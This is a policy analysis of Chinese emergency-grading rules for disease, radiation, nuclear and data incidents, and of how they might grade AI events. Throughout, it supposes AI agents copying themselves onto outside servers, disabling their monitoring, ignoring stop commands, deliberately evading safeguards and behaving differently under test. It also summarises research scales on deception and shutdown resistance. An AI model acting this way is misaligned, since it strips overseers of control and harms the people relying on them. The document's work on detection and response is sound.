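In May 2026, TC260 released another guideline on developing, providing and using AI applications. World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the guideline is for reference and calls for human control, emergency response and ways to intervene at key stages. The report doesn't mention event grades or colours. TC260's framework has reached version 3.0, and its appendix on grading covers the risks of AI systems.

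As of early October 2026, none of these documents is known to set a separate severity scale for AI events. A ministry or city could have included one in a lesser-known plan, since many authorities in China write emergency plans.

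## Chinese grading rules that do not wait for victims

Chinese rules on disease and radiation can give an event a high grade before anyone has died, and sometimes before anyone is ill. An epidemic is easiest to stop when only a few people have it, so a grade based on deaths would come too late to help much. The same could be true of an AI system that is copying itself from one company's servers to another's.

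### New diseases and missing pathogens

The February 2006 national plan for public health emergencies, *国家突发公共卫生事件应急预案*, sets out how they are graded. Section 1.3 lists seven kinds of especially major event, none of which depends on a number of cases or deaths.

| Especially major event | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Pneumonic plague or pulmonary anthrax in a large or medium-sized city, or in two or more provinces | Tendency to spread |
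| SARS, or human infection with highly pathogenic bird flu | Tendency to spread |
| Unexplained group illness in several provinces | Tendency to spread |
| A new infectious disease, or one not found in China before | Tendency to spread |
| or a disease China had eradicated, such as smallpox | Circulating again |
| Loss of a highly dangerous bacterial strain, virus strain or other pathogenic agent | None |
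| A very serious epidemic in a neighbouring country, or one linked to China by air | Imported cases that seriously endanger public health in China |
| Any other event that the national health department puts in this grade | None |

A "new" infectious disease is one found for the first time anywhere in the world. If doctors in one city found four patients with an unknown virus, two of whom had caught it from the others, the outbreak could be graded especially major even if all four were recovering. Under the thresholds for workplace accidents, an accident affecting four people, none seriously injured, would be graded general.

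The plan doesn't define a "tendency to spread" (扩散趋势), so officials who want a lower grade can dispute whether an outbreak has one. On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission reported no clear evidence that the city's new pneumonia was passing between people. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January 2020 that it was. Between those dates, an official could have argued that the illness was new but had no tendency to spread.

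If a laboratory loses a vial of a highly dangerous virus, the loss counts as an especially major event even if no one is infected. The plan doesn't list which pathogens are dangerous enough to qualify, so officials need another source for that.

*群体性不明原因疾病应急处置方案（试行）*, a trial response plan, sets a more precise test for unexplained illness. At least three people in one place, such as a school, village or building site, must have the same symptoms, usually within two weeks. At least one case must be severe or fatal, and experts convened by a hospital at county level or above must have failed to explain the illness. The event is major if the illness appears in several counties of one province, and especially major if it appears in two or more provinces and tends to spread.

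This test still requires a seriously ill patient, but officials don't need to know the cause of the illness. A similar test for AI could be met if three AI agents at different companies copied themselves to outside servers within two weeks and engineers couldn't explain why. Regulators would have to decide what counts as the same behaviour and whose engineers to ask. They would also need a substitute for provinces, since an agent can cross a provincial border without anyone noticing. The number of companies affected might work better.

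### The 2025 law on public health emergencies

The 2006 grades still seem to be in use, but they now come under *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025), a law in force since 1 November 2025. Article 2 makes the national health department responsible for the grading standards, together with the disease control authority and other departments. These bodies don't appear to have published new standards as of early October 2026. *Grading of public health emergencies*, an English page from China CDC, the national disease control centre, takes its grades from the national plan. Its translations can mislead, because it uses "serious" for the second grade (重大) and "major" for the third (较大).

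Parts of the 2006 plan are out of date. It names mpox and Ebola as diseases found abroad but not in China. But *2026年7月中国需关注的突发公共卫生事件风险评估* (2026), a monthly risk assessment by disease control experts, describes a continuing risk of imported mpox cases and local spread. A list of dangerous AI behaviours would probably go out of date faster than a list of diseases.

The same assessment shows how experts can judge a trend before an event. An Ebola outbreak was growing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the experts thought it could reach China but was unlikely to do so, or to spread there if it did. If one infected traveller had landed in Shanghai that month, the disease would have been new to China, but the forecast would have counted against a "tendency to spread". Officials could then have kept the event below the top grade until they found a second case, unless they used another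 criterion.

The new law is more specific about reporting than about grades. Medical institutions and on-duty staff must report actual or potential emergencies online within two hours, a deadline that Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) highlighted when the legislature adopted the law. Testing laboratories also have two hours to tell the local disease control centre. Other organisations must report immediately if an emergency has happened or may happen on their premises.

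Under Article 32, people and organisations aren't legally liable if an investigation finds that what they reported wasn't an emergency. Article 34 forbids anyone to interfere with a report. The law does punish people who deliberately invent emergencies. An organisation that hides a possible emergency can receive a warning, or a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if the consequences are serious.

This combination would suit AI companies well. An engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely may be wrong about the danger, and a company may fear that a report will lead to an investigation of everything else it does. A rule like Article 32 would remove the penalty for an honest mistake, though it wouldn't stop a regulator who came to check the report from investigating the company's other activities.

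Officials can also warn people without telling the whole country. *传染病疫情预警管理办法(试行)*, the disease control authority's trial measures of July 2025, sets out three forms of warning: health advice to the public, alerts to the departments, places and hospitals at risk, and recommendations to the government. An alert about a flaw in a widely used AI model would give the companies that run the model time to fix the flaw before attackers read about it.

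### Lost and stolen radioactive sources

Radioactive sources are sealed pieces of radioactive material that hospitals, factories and oil companies use in their equipment. Order 449, the State Council's *放射性同位素与射线装置安全和防护条例*, divides them into five classes by the harm they could do to people and the environment. *放射源分类办法*, the rules for assigning the classes, sets thresholds for 64 common sources in becquerels (radioactive decays per second).

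Changzhi, a city in Shanxi province, uses these classes to grade accidents in an annex to its radiation emergency plan. The table below adds the thresholds for americium-241, a radioactive metal.

| Class | What contact could do without protection | Americium-241 threshold (becquerels) | Event grade if lost, stolen or out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Kill within minutes to an hour | 60 trillion | Major |
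| II | Kill within hours to days | 600 billion | Major |
| III | Cause permanent injury within hours, or kill within days to weeks | 60 billion | Large |
| IV | Cause temporary injury after long, close contact | 600 million | General |
| V | Cause no permanent injury | 10,000 | General |

If thieves take a source containing 700 billion becquerels of americium-241 from a warehouse, officials in Changzhi can look up its class and grade the theft as major without guessing where the thieves are going or whether they will open the container. The city's table gives the loss of a very dangerous source like this one the same grade as an accident that causes one or two acute radiation deaths.

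An event can count as a radiation accident even if no one is hurt. A glossary from Shanghai's Chongming district defines a radiation accident as the loss, theft or loss of control of a radioactive source, or an accidental exposure caused by other radioactive material or equipment. Order 449 is still current. Shanghai's September 2026 draft plan for nuclear and radiation accidents lists it among its legal bases.

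In Changzhi, the theft or loss of a class I or II radioactive source is graded especially major, the top grade, only if it also causes severe contamination over a wide area. A lost pathogen gets the top grade automatically. This difference makes sense because a virus, unlike a piece of americium, can multiply after it leaves the laboratory, though the drafters may have had a simpler reason for it.

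AI is closer to the virus in this respect. The closest equivalent to stealing a radioactive source is stealing a model's weights, the files that contain its trained abilities. One thief can give copies to a thousand people. Police can end the danger from a stolen source by recovering its metal capsule, but if they seized a thief's computer, they might not know whether other copies existed. The owner might not notice the theft, since the original files would still be there.

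To grade such a theft, officials would need classes for models like those for radioactive sources. A developer could test a model for dangerous abilities and give it a class before releasing it, so that nobody had to start testing after the theft. Americium's radioactivity falls at a known rate, but a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or trains it further, so its class would need regular checks.

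The radiation rules also cover radioactive sources that are out of control (失控), and Chinese writers use the same word for AI acting outside human control. Unlike an AI agent, however, a radioactive source can't act on its own. Officials would need to decide whether an agent was out of control as soon as it exceeded its permissions, or only when its operator could no longer stop it.

### The condition of a nuclear plant

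The 1993 regulation on nuclear plant emergencies, *核电厂核事故应急管理条例*, applies to accidents that may release radioactive material as well as those that already have. The national nuclear emergency plan, *国家核应急预案* (revised in 2013), matches each of four emergency states to a response level.

| Emergency state | Condition of the plant and reach of the accident | Response level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency standby (应急待命) | Something has happened that could endanger the plant's safety | IV |
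| Plant emergency (厂房应急) | The effects are limited to part of the site | III |
| Site emergency (场区应急) | The effects extend across the site but don't seriously affect the public outside | II |
| Off-site emergency (场外应急) | The effects go beyond the site boundary and may seriously endanger the public | I |

These states determine what staff and officials should do while an accident is developing. They are not event grades like those on the international nuclear event scale, which describe how serious an event was. A plant can enter standby because a flood is approaching and leave it a day later without having had an accident.

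The plant's emergency organisation decides which emergency state applies, but the national authority must approve any move into or out of an off-site emergency. At lower levels, the people who know most about the reactor's condition can act without waiting for national approval.

Operators also need to know when to move from one state to the next. In October 2021 the National Nuclear Safety Administration circulated a draft guide for pressurised water reactors on "emergency action levels", which are preset conditions for entering each emergency state. The drafting notes describe these levels as vital for judging a plant's emergency state and trace them to American regulation. For example, if a plant defines the loss of all electrical power for a set number of minutes as a site emergency, the shift supervisor can declare one once that time has passed, without estimating how many people might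 later get cancer.

This is probably the best Chinese model for an AI system that its owner watches closely. The owner could decide in advance which failures matter, such as an agent obtaining a password it shouldn't have, disabling its monitoring or continuing to run after a stop command. All of these can happen without victims, and can often be identified from computer logs.

Reactor engineers can choose thresholds that leave time to act because they know how a loss of cooling leads to damaged fuel and then to a release. AI engineers have much less experience of how one failure leads to the next. An agent may also go from a test environment to the open internet in seconds, too fast for a person to declare any intermediate stage.

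### Events that could still grow

The rules above apply to particular dangers, but the National Overall Plan has two clauses that could apply to almost any event. One is the early-reporting rule in Section 3.3.1, which covers events that may "evolve" (演化) into major or especially major ones, whatever their present grade. The duty to report falls mainly on local party committees and governments, but the organisation involved must also report its own event truthfully and keep reporting as it develops. The items to report include the damage so far and how the event is developing.

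For an AI event, this clause could bring in senior officials while the harm is still small. Suppose an agent has copied itself to three companies' servers and is trying to enter hundreds more. It has caused little financial loss, so the event might be graded general under the network tables. A county official who learns of it and thinks it may become major must still report it at once. The clause sets no deadline in minutes and doesn't raise the event's grade.

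The Emergency Response Law also imposes duties that begin before an event. Under Article 33, provincial and city governments must investigate, register and assess hazards in their areas that could easily cause major or especially major events. The article covers natural disasters, accidents and public health events. Since the plan counts network security incidents as accidents, officials could try to register a dangerous AI system under this article. Article 35 requires every organisation to report emergencies that may happen on its premises, in accordance with the relevant rules. This includes AI developers, but without detailed rules they can't easily tell which test results to report.

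Section 3.3.2 of the National Overall Plan requires officials to "decisively" raise the response level for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary (小概率、高风险、超常规). This lets them send far more help than the event's grade would normally bring. The clause doesn't set the number of levels or name the person who decides. It also comes in a paragraph about what to do after an emergency has occurred, so a dangerous result in a laboratory test might not be enough to trigger it.

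The requirement that an event be "improbable" is awkward for AI. The first time an AI agent spread through hundreds of companies, the event would surely qualify. If such events happened every month, officials could argue that the tenth was no longer improbable, even though it might be just as dangerous as the first.

The 2006 public health plan handles growing events more practically. Section 4.1 requires officials to raise the warning and response levels when an event keeps expanding, and to lower them when it is contained and won't spread further. They investigate, treat patients and check the facts at the same time. Officials should find it easier to act early when they know they can reverse a decision. AI rules could also use adjustable levels, without defining an extreme event.

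### Potential harm in MIIT's table

MIIT's data security plan, the closest of these rules to AI, allows an incident to be graded on potential harm. The last criterion for an especially major incident covers anything else that has caused or "may cause" (可能造成) especially major harm or impact. The three lower grades have matching criteria for major, large and general harm.

Officials could use the numbers in the same table to grade potential harm, even though the wording looks circular. Suppose a thief steals passwords to a telecoms database with 120 million customers' records but hasn't opened it yet. A leak would affect more than the 100 million people needed for the top grade, so an official could call the potential harm especially major without inventing a new scale. The official would still have to judge how likely the leak was.

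Section 1.4 of the plan makes the "may cause" criterion harder to use, because it defines a data security incident as one that has harmed national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights. On a strict reading, a near miss isn't an incident, so it can't have a grade. The two provisions can both apply if some harm has begun and could get much worse. The password theft would probably qualify, because the thief has already obtained data illegally and harmed the company's rights.

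The plan's flowchart leaves out the "may cause" criterion at every grade, as well as the criterion for threats to national security and the public interest. An official working from the flowchart would see criteria for production stoppages, outages, radio interference, losses and numbers of people, and could easily treat the stolen passwords as a general incident. Under the full table, a few pages earlier, the same theft could be graded as especially major.

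The reporting form has a similar gap. The company ticks a grade and describes the cause, the data and the affected area, but the form has no separate field for harm that may follow. The company can write "not yet clear" for the affected systems, organisations or area, so it can report before it has finished counting what was affected. A field for the worst plausible outcome would make the criterion more useful for both AI events and ordinary leaks.

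### Four triggers

These rules use four main signs of danger, and often combine them.

| Trigger | What officials need to find out | Existing Chinese rule | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of hazard | What it is and what it can do | New disease, class of radioactive source | A model with a tested dangerous ability |
| Loss of custody | Whether its holder still has control of it | Missing pathogen, stolen source | Stolen weights, or an agent its operator can't stop |
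| State of the system | Which parts or safeguards have failed | Nuclear emergency states | Monitoring or a stop command that no longer works |
| Trend | Whether the event is growing | Spreading disease, event that may become major | An agent on more servers every hour |

Under the disease and radiation rules, the kind of hazard is never enough on its own to set an event grade. A class I radioactive source in a locked store is dangerous, but it isn't an event, and neither is a virus in a secure laboratory. By the same reasoning, a model that performs alarmingly well in a test of hacking ability belongs on a register and may justify a warning, but officials would give it an event grade only if it escaped, was stolen or started misbehaving.

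The hazard matters more once something has happened. The theft of a film recommendation model and the theft of a model that can break into power grids are both losses of custody, but they shouldn't have the same grade. The radiation rules grade the theft of a radioactive source by the source's class.

Relying only on trend would miss some dangers. An agent that copied itself to 500 servers last week and has done nothing since isn't growing, but its operator may have lost control of it. Harm could also grow while the company keeps control, as when a model gives bad medical advice to more and more people but the company can switch it off at any time and all its safeguards may be working as designed.

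Under MIIT's "may cause" criterion, which specifies none of these signs, officials assess the harm that could follow, using whatever evidence they have. This makes it the easiest rule to apply to an unfamiliar AI event and to dispute.

### Whether officials can use open-ended clauses

A clause about events that "may become major" gives officials very little guidance, because almost any event could become major if enough things went wrong. Cautious county officials would have to report every computer fault, while those who wanted to avoid attention could report nothing and say the danger had seemed remote. After a disaster, investigators who knew the outcome might blame an official for missing something that was much less obvious at the time.

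The Zhengzhou investigators' call for numerical conditions supports this criticism. A clause on extreme events would have done little to help city leaders who didn't believe such heavy rain was possible, because officials have to recognise an extreme event before they can respond to it decisively.

But fixed numbers cover only the dangers their drafters anticipated. The network tables, for example, have no number for an AI agent that spreads without breaking anything. The nuclear guide can be precise because it covers one type of reactor that engineers know well. If Chinese regulators had written numerical thresholds for AI in 2022, they might have concentrated on chatbots and left out agents.

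Vague wording is more acceptable in a clause with minor consequences. An unnecessary report takes a few phone calls, so the broad wording of section 3.3.1 seems reasonable. A high event grade can change who commands the response and bring in the national ministry, so MIIT's "may cause" criterion needs clearer limits. There is political support for acting earlier, but that doesn't establish which AI events a county official should report. The State Council's emergency plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a shift towards "pre-emptive prevention", according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030*.

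The test for unexplained illness is a good compromise because a hospital can check for three similar cases in two weeks and a failed diagnosis without knowing the cause. The rules also let health authorities raise an event's grade on their own judgement, so an unusual case doesn't have to fit the test. An AI rule could work the same way, with a short list of failures that companies must always report and a named regulator who could act on anything else. A company that saw three unexplained escapes would then have to report them, and one that was worried after the first could still contact the regulator.

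## Ways to grade an AI event by where it could lead

If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, its operator has lost control of it, even if the agent then does nothing. Loss of control is one of the triggers in the Chinese rules on disease and radiation. But officials can't use those rules to decide whether the escape is a large event or an especially major one, because China has no official classes for AI models like those it has for radioactive sources.

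Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap, and older scales for nuclear plants and asteroids offer others. Officials could consider what the model can do, how many safeguards still work, how likely and how large the harm is, or how fast the event is growing. The choice matters because the same event can be graded general by one method and especially major by another.

### What the model can do

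Zhang and colleagues want China to adopt frontier safety policies, documents in which AI developers commit to safeguards in advance. Each policy sets dangerous capability thresholds, tests for whether a model has reached them, and the measures that follow if it has. For example, a company could promise that if a model can give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, it will tighten security around the model's files and block the relevant questions before release. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

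The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest AI measures for each.

| Phase | Suggested measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to dangerous capability thresholds, standard tests, direct contacts between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities, checks for suspicious queries, monitoring of computing clusters for rogue copies |
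| Response and rescue | Quick repairs, limits on access to the model, reports to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame, updated safety policies, regular exercises |

The policies belong mainly to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and make the policies compulsory for developers of the most advanced models. As the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky has pointed out, this approach lets people agree on what to do if a model reaches a threshold without agreeing on how soon it will.

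The best-known Chinese thresholds are the "yellow lines" and "red lines" of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) described the yellow line as an early-warning threshold. Models below it would need only basic testing, while those above would need stricter safety procedures. The two organisations included both lines in a risk management framework in July 2025.

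Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI have since adapted the framework for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The adapted version, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators that stronger safety measures are needed. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

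A yellow line is unrelated to a yellow warning under the Emergency Response Law. The warning is about an event that officials expect, but a model can cross a yellow line without anyone expecting an event.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports Shanghai AI Laboratory's first results. None of the models tested crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Yellow was therefore the normal state for persuasion, and an official couldn't have learned from a yellow grade that anything unusual had happened that day. The results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about current models.

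A capability is an ongoing condition, whereas an event starts at some point and needs a decision. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with ongoing harms that have no clear beginning or end, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. If such a harm keeps an alarm on permanently, the alarm becomes meaningless, but if it never triggers one, nobody responds to the harm.

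Their solution is to look for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. Banks already do something similar with fraud. Because it never stops, they escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For capabilities, the change could be a new model crossing a red line, which might justify a warning but not an event grade on its own.

The capability also has to be judged in context. Besides what the model can do, Tse and colleagues consider the setting in which people use it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Suppose two companies discover that their models can plan an attack on a power grid. One runs its model on its own servers and can cut off access within hours, while the other has already published its model's weights and can't take them back. Officials would have good reason to treat the second case as much more serious, even though the test results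 are identical.

Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should set more cautious test thresholds for open-weight models. This seems right, although a crossed threshold will then indicate different levels of danger at different companies.

### Who holds the test results

Developers run most of the tests, and few Chinese developers publish the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. Eight of the twenty signatories had broken the promise, so the problem isn't specific to China.

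Published thresholds are also hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests and how much safety margin they leave below each threshold. Companies can also change their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put such commitments into law.

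Outside testing would help. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk. But even with independent testers, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study of how governments could detect and respond to an AI system that escapes human oversight.

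### Signs that people are losing control

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are most reliable. Waiting for certainty is risky because containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues recommend shared detection criteria, clear escalation procedures, and protected channels for employees to report dangers.

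Gomez and colleagues propose a more specific rule, which is to escalate three kinds of incident immediately, even without confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and the developer losing control. They based the idea on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report.

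There is a case for acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The last condition fits stolen weights well, because the developer may know about the theft but not what the thief does next, while a hospital under attack may not know which model the attacker is using. By contrast, California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

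Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. One of the alerts was for an AI agent platform that had exposed its database. The realised harm scored 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 to 5 if attackers had exploited the flaw. Although the incident was recognised as a near miss, it still led to an alert rather than escalation. The framework was designed for deciding when countries need to coordinate, so a national regulator might reasonably be stricter.

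The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a colour scale for loss-of-control risk. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases the scale on seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The main signs at each level are listed below.

| Level | Colour | Main signs |
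|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | None of the behaviours observed |
| 1 | Green | Seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Orange | Consistent patterns across several deployments, or two behaviours together |
| 4 | Red | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
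| 5 | Black | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Measurable harm first appears at level 4, so the lower levels could prompt action before there are victims. The scale also has a level above red, which Zhengzhou's rain warnings lacked. But it mostly describes how common a problem has become, so it is closer to a set of warning levels than to a set of event grades. A first escape by a very capable agent could count as an "isolated incident" and therefore be graded only yellow. It is also unclear whether a case must show all the signs at a level or just some.

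Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the system may already be in wide use, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond. Officials who waited for a red warning could have very few options left.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, places each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm). It does not rely on how common the behaviour is. This would suit a case in which an agent had copied itself to 500 servers and then shown no further activity. Few people would be affected so far, but removing every copy could be very difficult.

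### Counting the safeguards that are left

Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which can grade even events that caused no harm in the end. It has seven levels, with incidents at levels 1 to 3 and accidents at levels 4 to 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated level 7 and Three Mile Island level 5.

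*The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how officials choose a level using three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and "defence in depth", the overlapping safeguards that prevent an accident. The event gets the highest level it reaches on any of these. Without the third criterion, most events would be at level 0, because most equipment failures at nuclear sites don't hurt anyone.

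In one of the manual's examples, ice blocked the water intake at a power station. One reactor kept running for about an hour with none of its backup generators available, so its safety depended on the public grid and its own main turbines. The event was rated level 3 although it had no actual consequences. The reactor lost its grid connection a little over an hour after the first generator came back, and by then two of the four generators were working.

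For research reactors and many other sites, officials first work out the worst accident that could happen if every safeguard failed, then count the independent layers of protection still in place. They can then raise the rating by one level for problems such as a weak safety culture or a single fault that could disable several safeguards at once.

This could work for AI. Suppose an agent has four safeguards: limited permissions, a sealed test environment, a monitoring program and a stop command. The table below, which does not come from the manual, illustrates how the grade could rise as these safeguards fail.

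| Safeguards still working | Film recommendation agent | Agent able to attack power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Three | No event grade | General |
| Two | No event grade | Large |
| One | General | Major |
| None | General | Especially major |

Under this method, the model's capability sets the highest grade an event can receive, and the number of working safeguards determines how close the event's grade comes to that maximum. Officials don't have to estimate a probability. The IAEA's manual takes the same approach, basing the grade on which further safeguards would have to fail before an accident could happen.

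The count is reliable only if the safeguards are independent. If the monitoring program runs on a copy of the same model as the agent, one flaw could make both fail, and they should probably count as one safeguard. In another of the manual's examples, a voltage surge disabled two of a reactor's four backup power units. The event's rating rose from level 1 to level 2 because the same surge could easily have disabled all four.

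A more serious difficulty is that an AI agent, unlike ice at a power station, can look for ways around safeguards. An agent that has deliberately disabled its monitoring may go on to interfere with its stop command, so the remaining safeguards offer less protection than they would after an ordinary fault. One solution would be to raise the event's grade by one for deliberate evasion, much as INES adds a level for a shared weakness.

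The company would also know more about its safeguards than the regulator would. It could claim that a stop command still worked without having tried it. The regulator could therefore count only safeguards that the company had tested recently or could demonstrate on request.

Chinese regulators would need to change how the nuclear method limits ratings for weakened safeguards. INES never rates an event above level 3 for weakened safeguards alone, and the limit is lower at sites where even the worst accident would be small. This is sensible for a scale that explains events to the public, but the IAEA warns against using INES to decide on emergency action. While an event is still developing, its provisional level is also likely to reflect only what has happened so far. China's preliminary assessment helps decide who takes command, so a similar limit could leave a county in charge of the response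 to an AI agent with no working safeguards, just because the agent hadn't hurt anyone yet.

INES also excludes malicious acts. An AI scale would have to include them, because the theft of model weights and deliberate misuse are among the events officials would most need to grade.

### Chance and size together

Astronomers use the Torino scale, adopted at a meeting in Turin in 1999, to rate asteroids and comets from 0 to 10 by their chance of hitting Earth and the energy of the impact. An object with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing local destruction is at level 3, and one with the same chance of devastating a region is at level 4. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain.

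In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent in February, then fell almost to zero within a week. The estimate rose because new observations narrowed the range of possible paths and Earth, still within that range, took up a larger share of it. It fell when further observations showed that the asteroid would miss. The asteroid's course did not change during this time.

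An AI investigation could go the same way. The estimated danger might rise for two days as engineers ruled out harmless explanations, then disappear when they found the real one. A high early grade would still have been justified if it matched the evidence at the time. Officials would need to explain this to the public, because repeated false alarms could cause warning fatigue.

The main objection to using this method for AI is that the probabilities are much less reliable. Astronomers calculate theirs from the laws of motion and can check them against new observations. Nobody has an equivalent way to calculate how likely an escaped agent is to attack a bank, so officials would rely on expert judgement.

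Even with a reliable probability, graders would need a rule for turning it into a grade. Suppose they use MIIT's bands for direct loss to grade an AI event. Experts think the event has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10 billion yuan and will otherwise cost nothing.

| Decision rule | Loss used (yuan) | Event grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest outcome | 0 | General |
| Expected loss (2% × 10 billion) | 200 million | Major |
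| Worst case | 10 billion | Especially major |

Officials who agree on every fact could still choose different grades, depending on which possible outcome they use. County officials who want to keep control of the event could use the likeliest outcome, while those who fear blame could use the worst case. The emergency plan needs to specify which outcome to use before an event happens, or the grade will depend on what the official wants.

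Grading by the most likely outcome is the easiest of the three methods to reject. Of fifty events like this, about one would be expected to cost 10 billion yuan, but officials would have graded all fifty as general. Grading by the worst case would instead put most faults in a powerful AI system in the top grade, which would then no longer help officials set priorities.

Expected loss is a better basis for the grade, and it works even with quite poor estimates. In this example, the grade is major for any probability from 1 per cent to just under 10 per cent, so one expert could estimate 2 per cent and another 8 per cent without changing the grade. If their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 20 per cent, however, the grade could be anything from general to especially major, and the calculation would only make a guess look precise.

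Events with the same expected loss may also need different kinds of help. A 2% chance of losing 10 billion yuan has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 200 million, but a 10 billion yuan loss could overwhelm a city. Officials could use the expected loss to set the grade and the worst plausible case to decide whom to tell. The National Overall Plan already separates the two to some extent, because it requires early reporting of events that may become major, whatever their current grade.

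Another option is to grade by the worst outcome that has at least a certain probability. The example would be graded especially major if the minimum were 1 per cent, but general if it were 5 per cent. This rule is simple and prevents officials from using far-fetched scenarios. Its weakness is that the grade can depend on whether an expert estimates a probability of 4 or 6 per cent.

### How long officials have

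An asteroid's Torino rating doesn't depend on whether it could hit Earth in five years or fifty. For an AI event that is spreading, the time left may matter more than its present size. If the event keeps doubling at a steady rate, officials can calculate when it will reach a threshold:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present size)

The logarithm gives the number of times the event has to double. Suppose an AI system has exposed 10,000 people's data and the number doubles every 6 hours. The table compares this leak with one that doubles every hour, using the thresholds for ordinary personal data that MIIT and CAC share. Both leaks are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that nothing slows their growth.

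| People affected | Event grade | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Large | 6.6 | 40 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 10 million | Major | 10.0 | 60 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 million | Especially major | 13.3 | 80 hours | 13.3 hours |

At 10,000 people, both leaks are graded general, so the company probably doesn't have to tell CAC about either. In the faster one, the duty to report begins after 6.6 hours, when the number of people affected reaches 1 million. If the company and the province then use the full five hours that most operators' reports can take, CAC will learn of the leak only about 1 hour and 40 minutes before it reaches the top threshold.

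The slower leak leaves officials much more time. Even if CAC heard about it five hours after it became major, they would have about 15 hours to assemble experts, check the company's figures and order repairs before the leak became especially major. MIIT's deadlines for officials are in minutes, which would help with either leak, but only once the company had reported it.

The reporting deadlines that Zhang and colleagues describe in other countries would be too long for the faster leak. California allows 24 hours for incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. These rules cover different kinds of incident, but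 an event that doubled every hour could grow ten-thousandfold before any deadline passed.

Officials could therefore grade an event by the size it is likely to reach before their response takes effect. Suppose reporting takes 5 hours and closing the leak takes another 6. After 11 hours, the slower leak would have exposed about 36,000 people's data and would still be graded general. The faster one would have exposed about 20 million people's data, so officials could grade it major from the start, even though the two leaks look the same when the company discovers them.

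An error in the doubling time affects the calculation much more than an error in the number of victims, and early estimates of the doubling time are likely to be poor. If the company has missed half the victims, each threshold arrives only one doubling time earlier. A company that counts 10,000 people at nine o'clock and 11,000 at ten would estimate a doubling time of about 7.3 hours. If the second count should have been 12,000, the doubling time is only 3.8 hours, and every threshold arrives in about half the time.

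Real events also stop doubling eventually. If the database contains only 3 million people's records, the leak can never be graded above "large" by this measure. An agent that spreads through a particular software flaw will slow down as it runs out of vulnerable servers. Officials should find out these limits before they use the formula, since it could otherwise turn a few hours of fast growth into a projection of more victims than there are people in China.

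The formula can also make an event look too mild. A thief with one password may copy an entire database at once, with no steady growth to measure. For the quiet agent on 500 servers, the time to every threshold would be infinite, so counting the remaining safeguards would be a better way to grade it.

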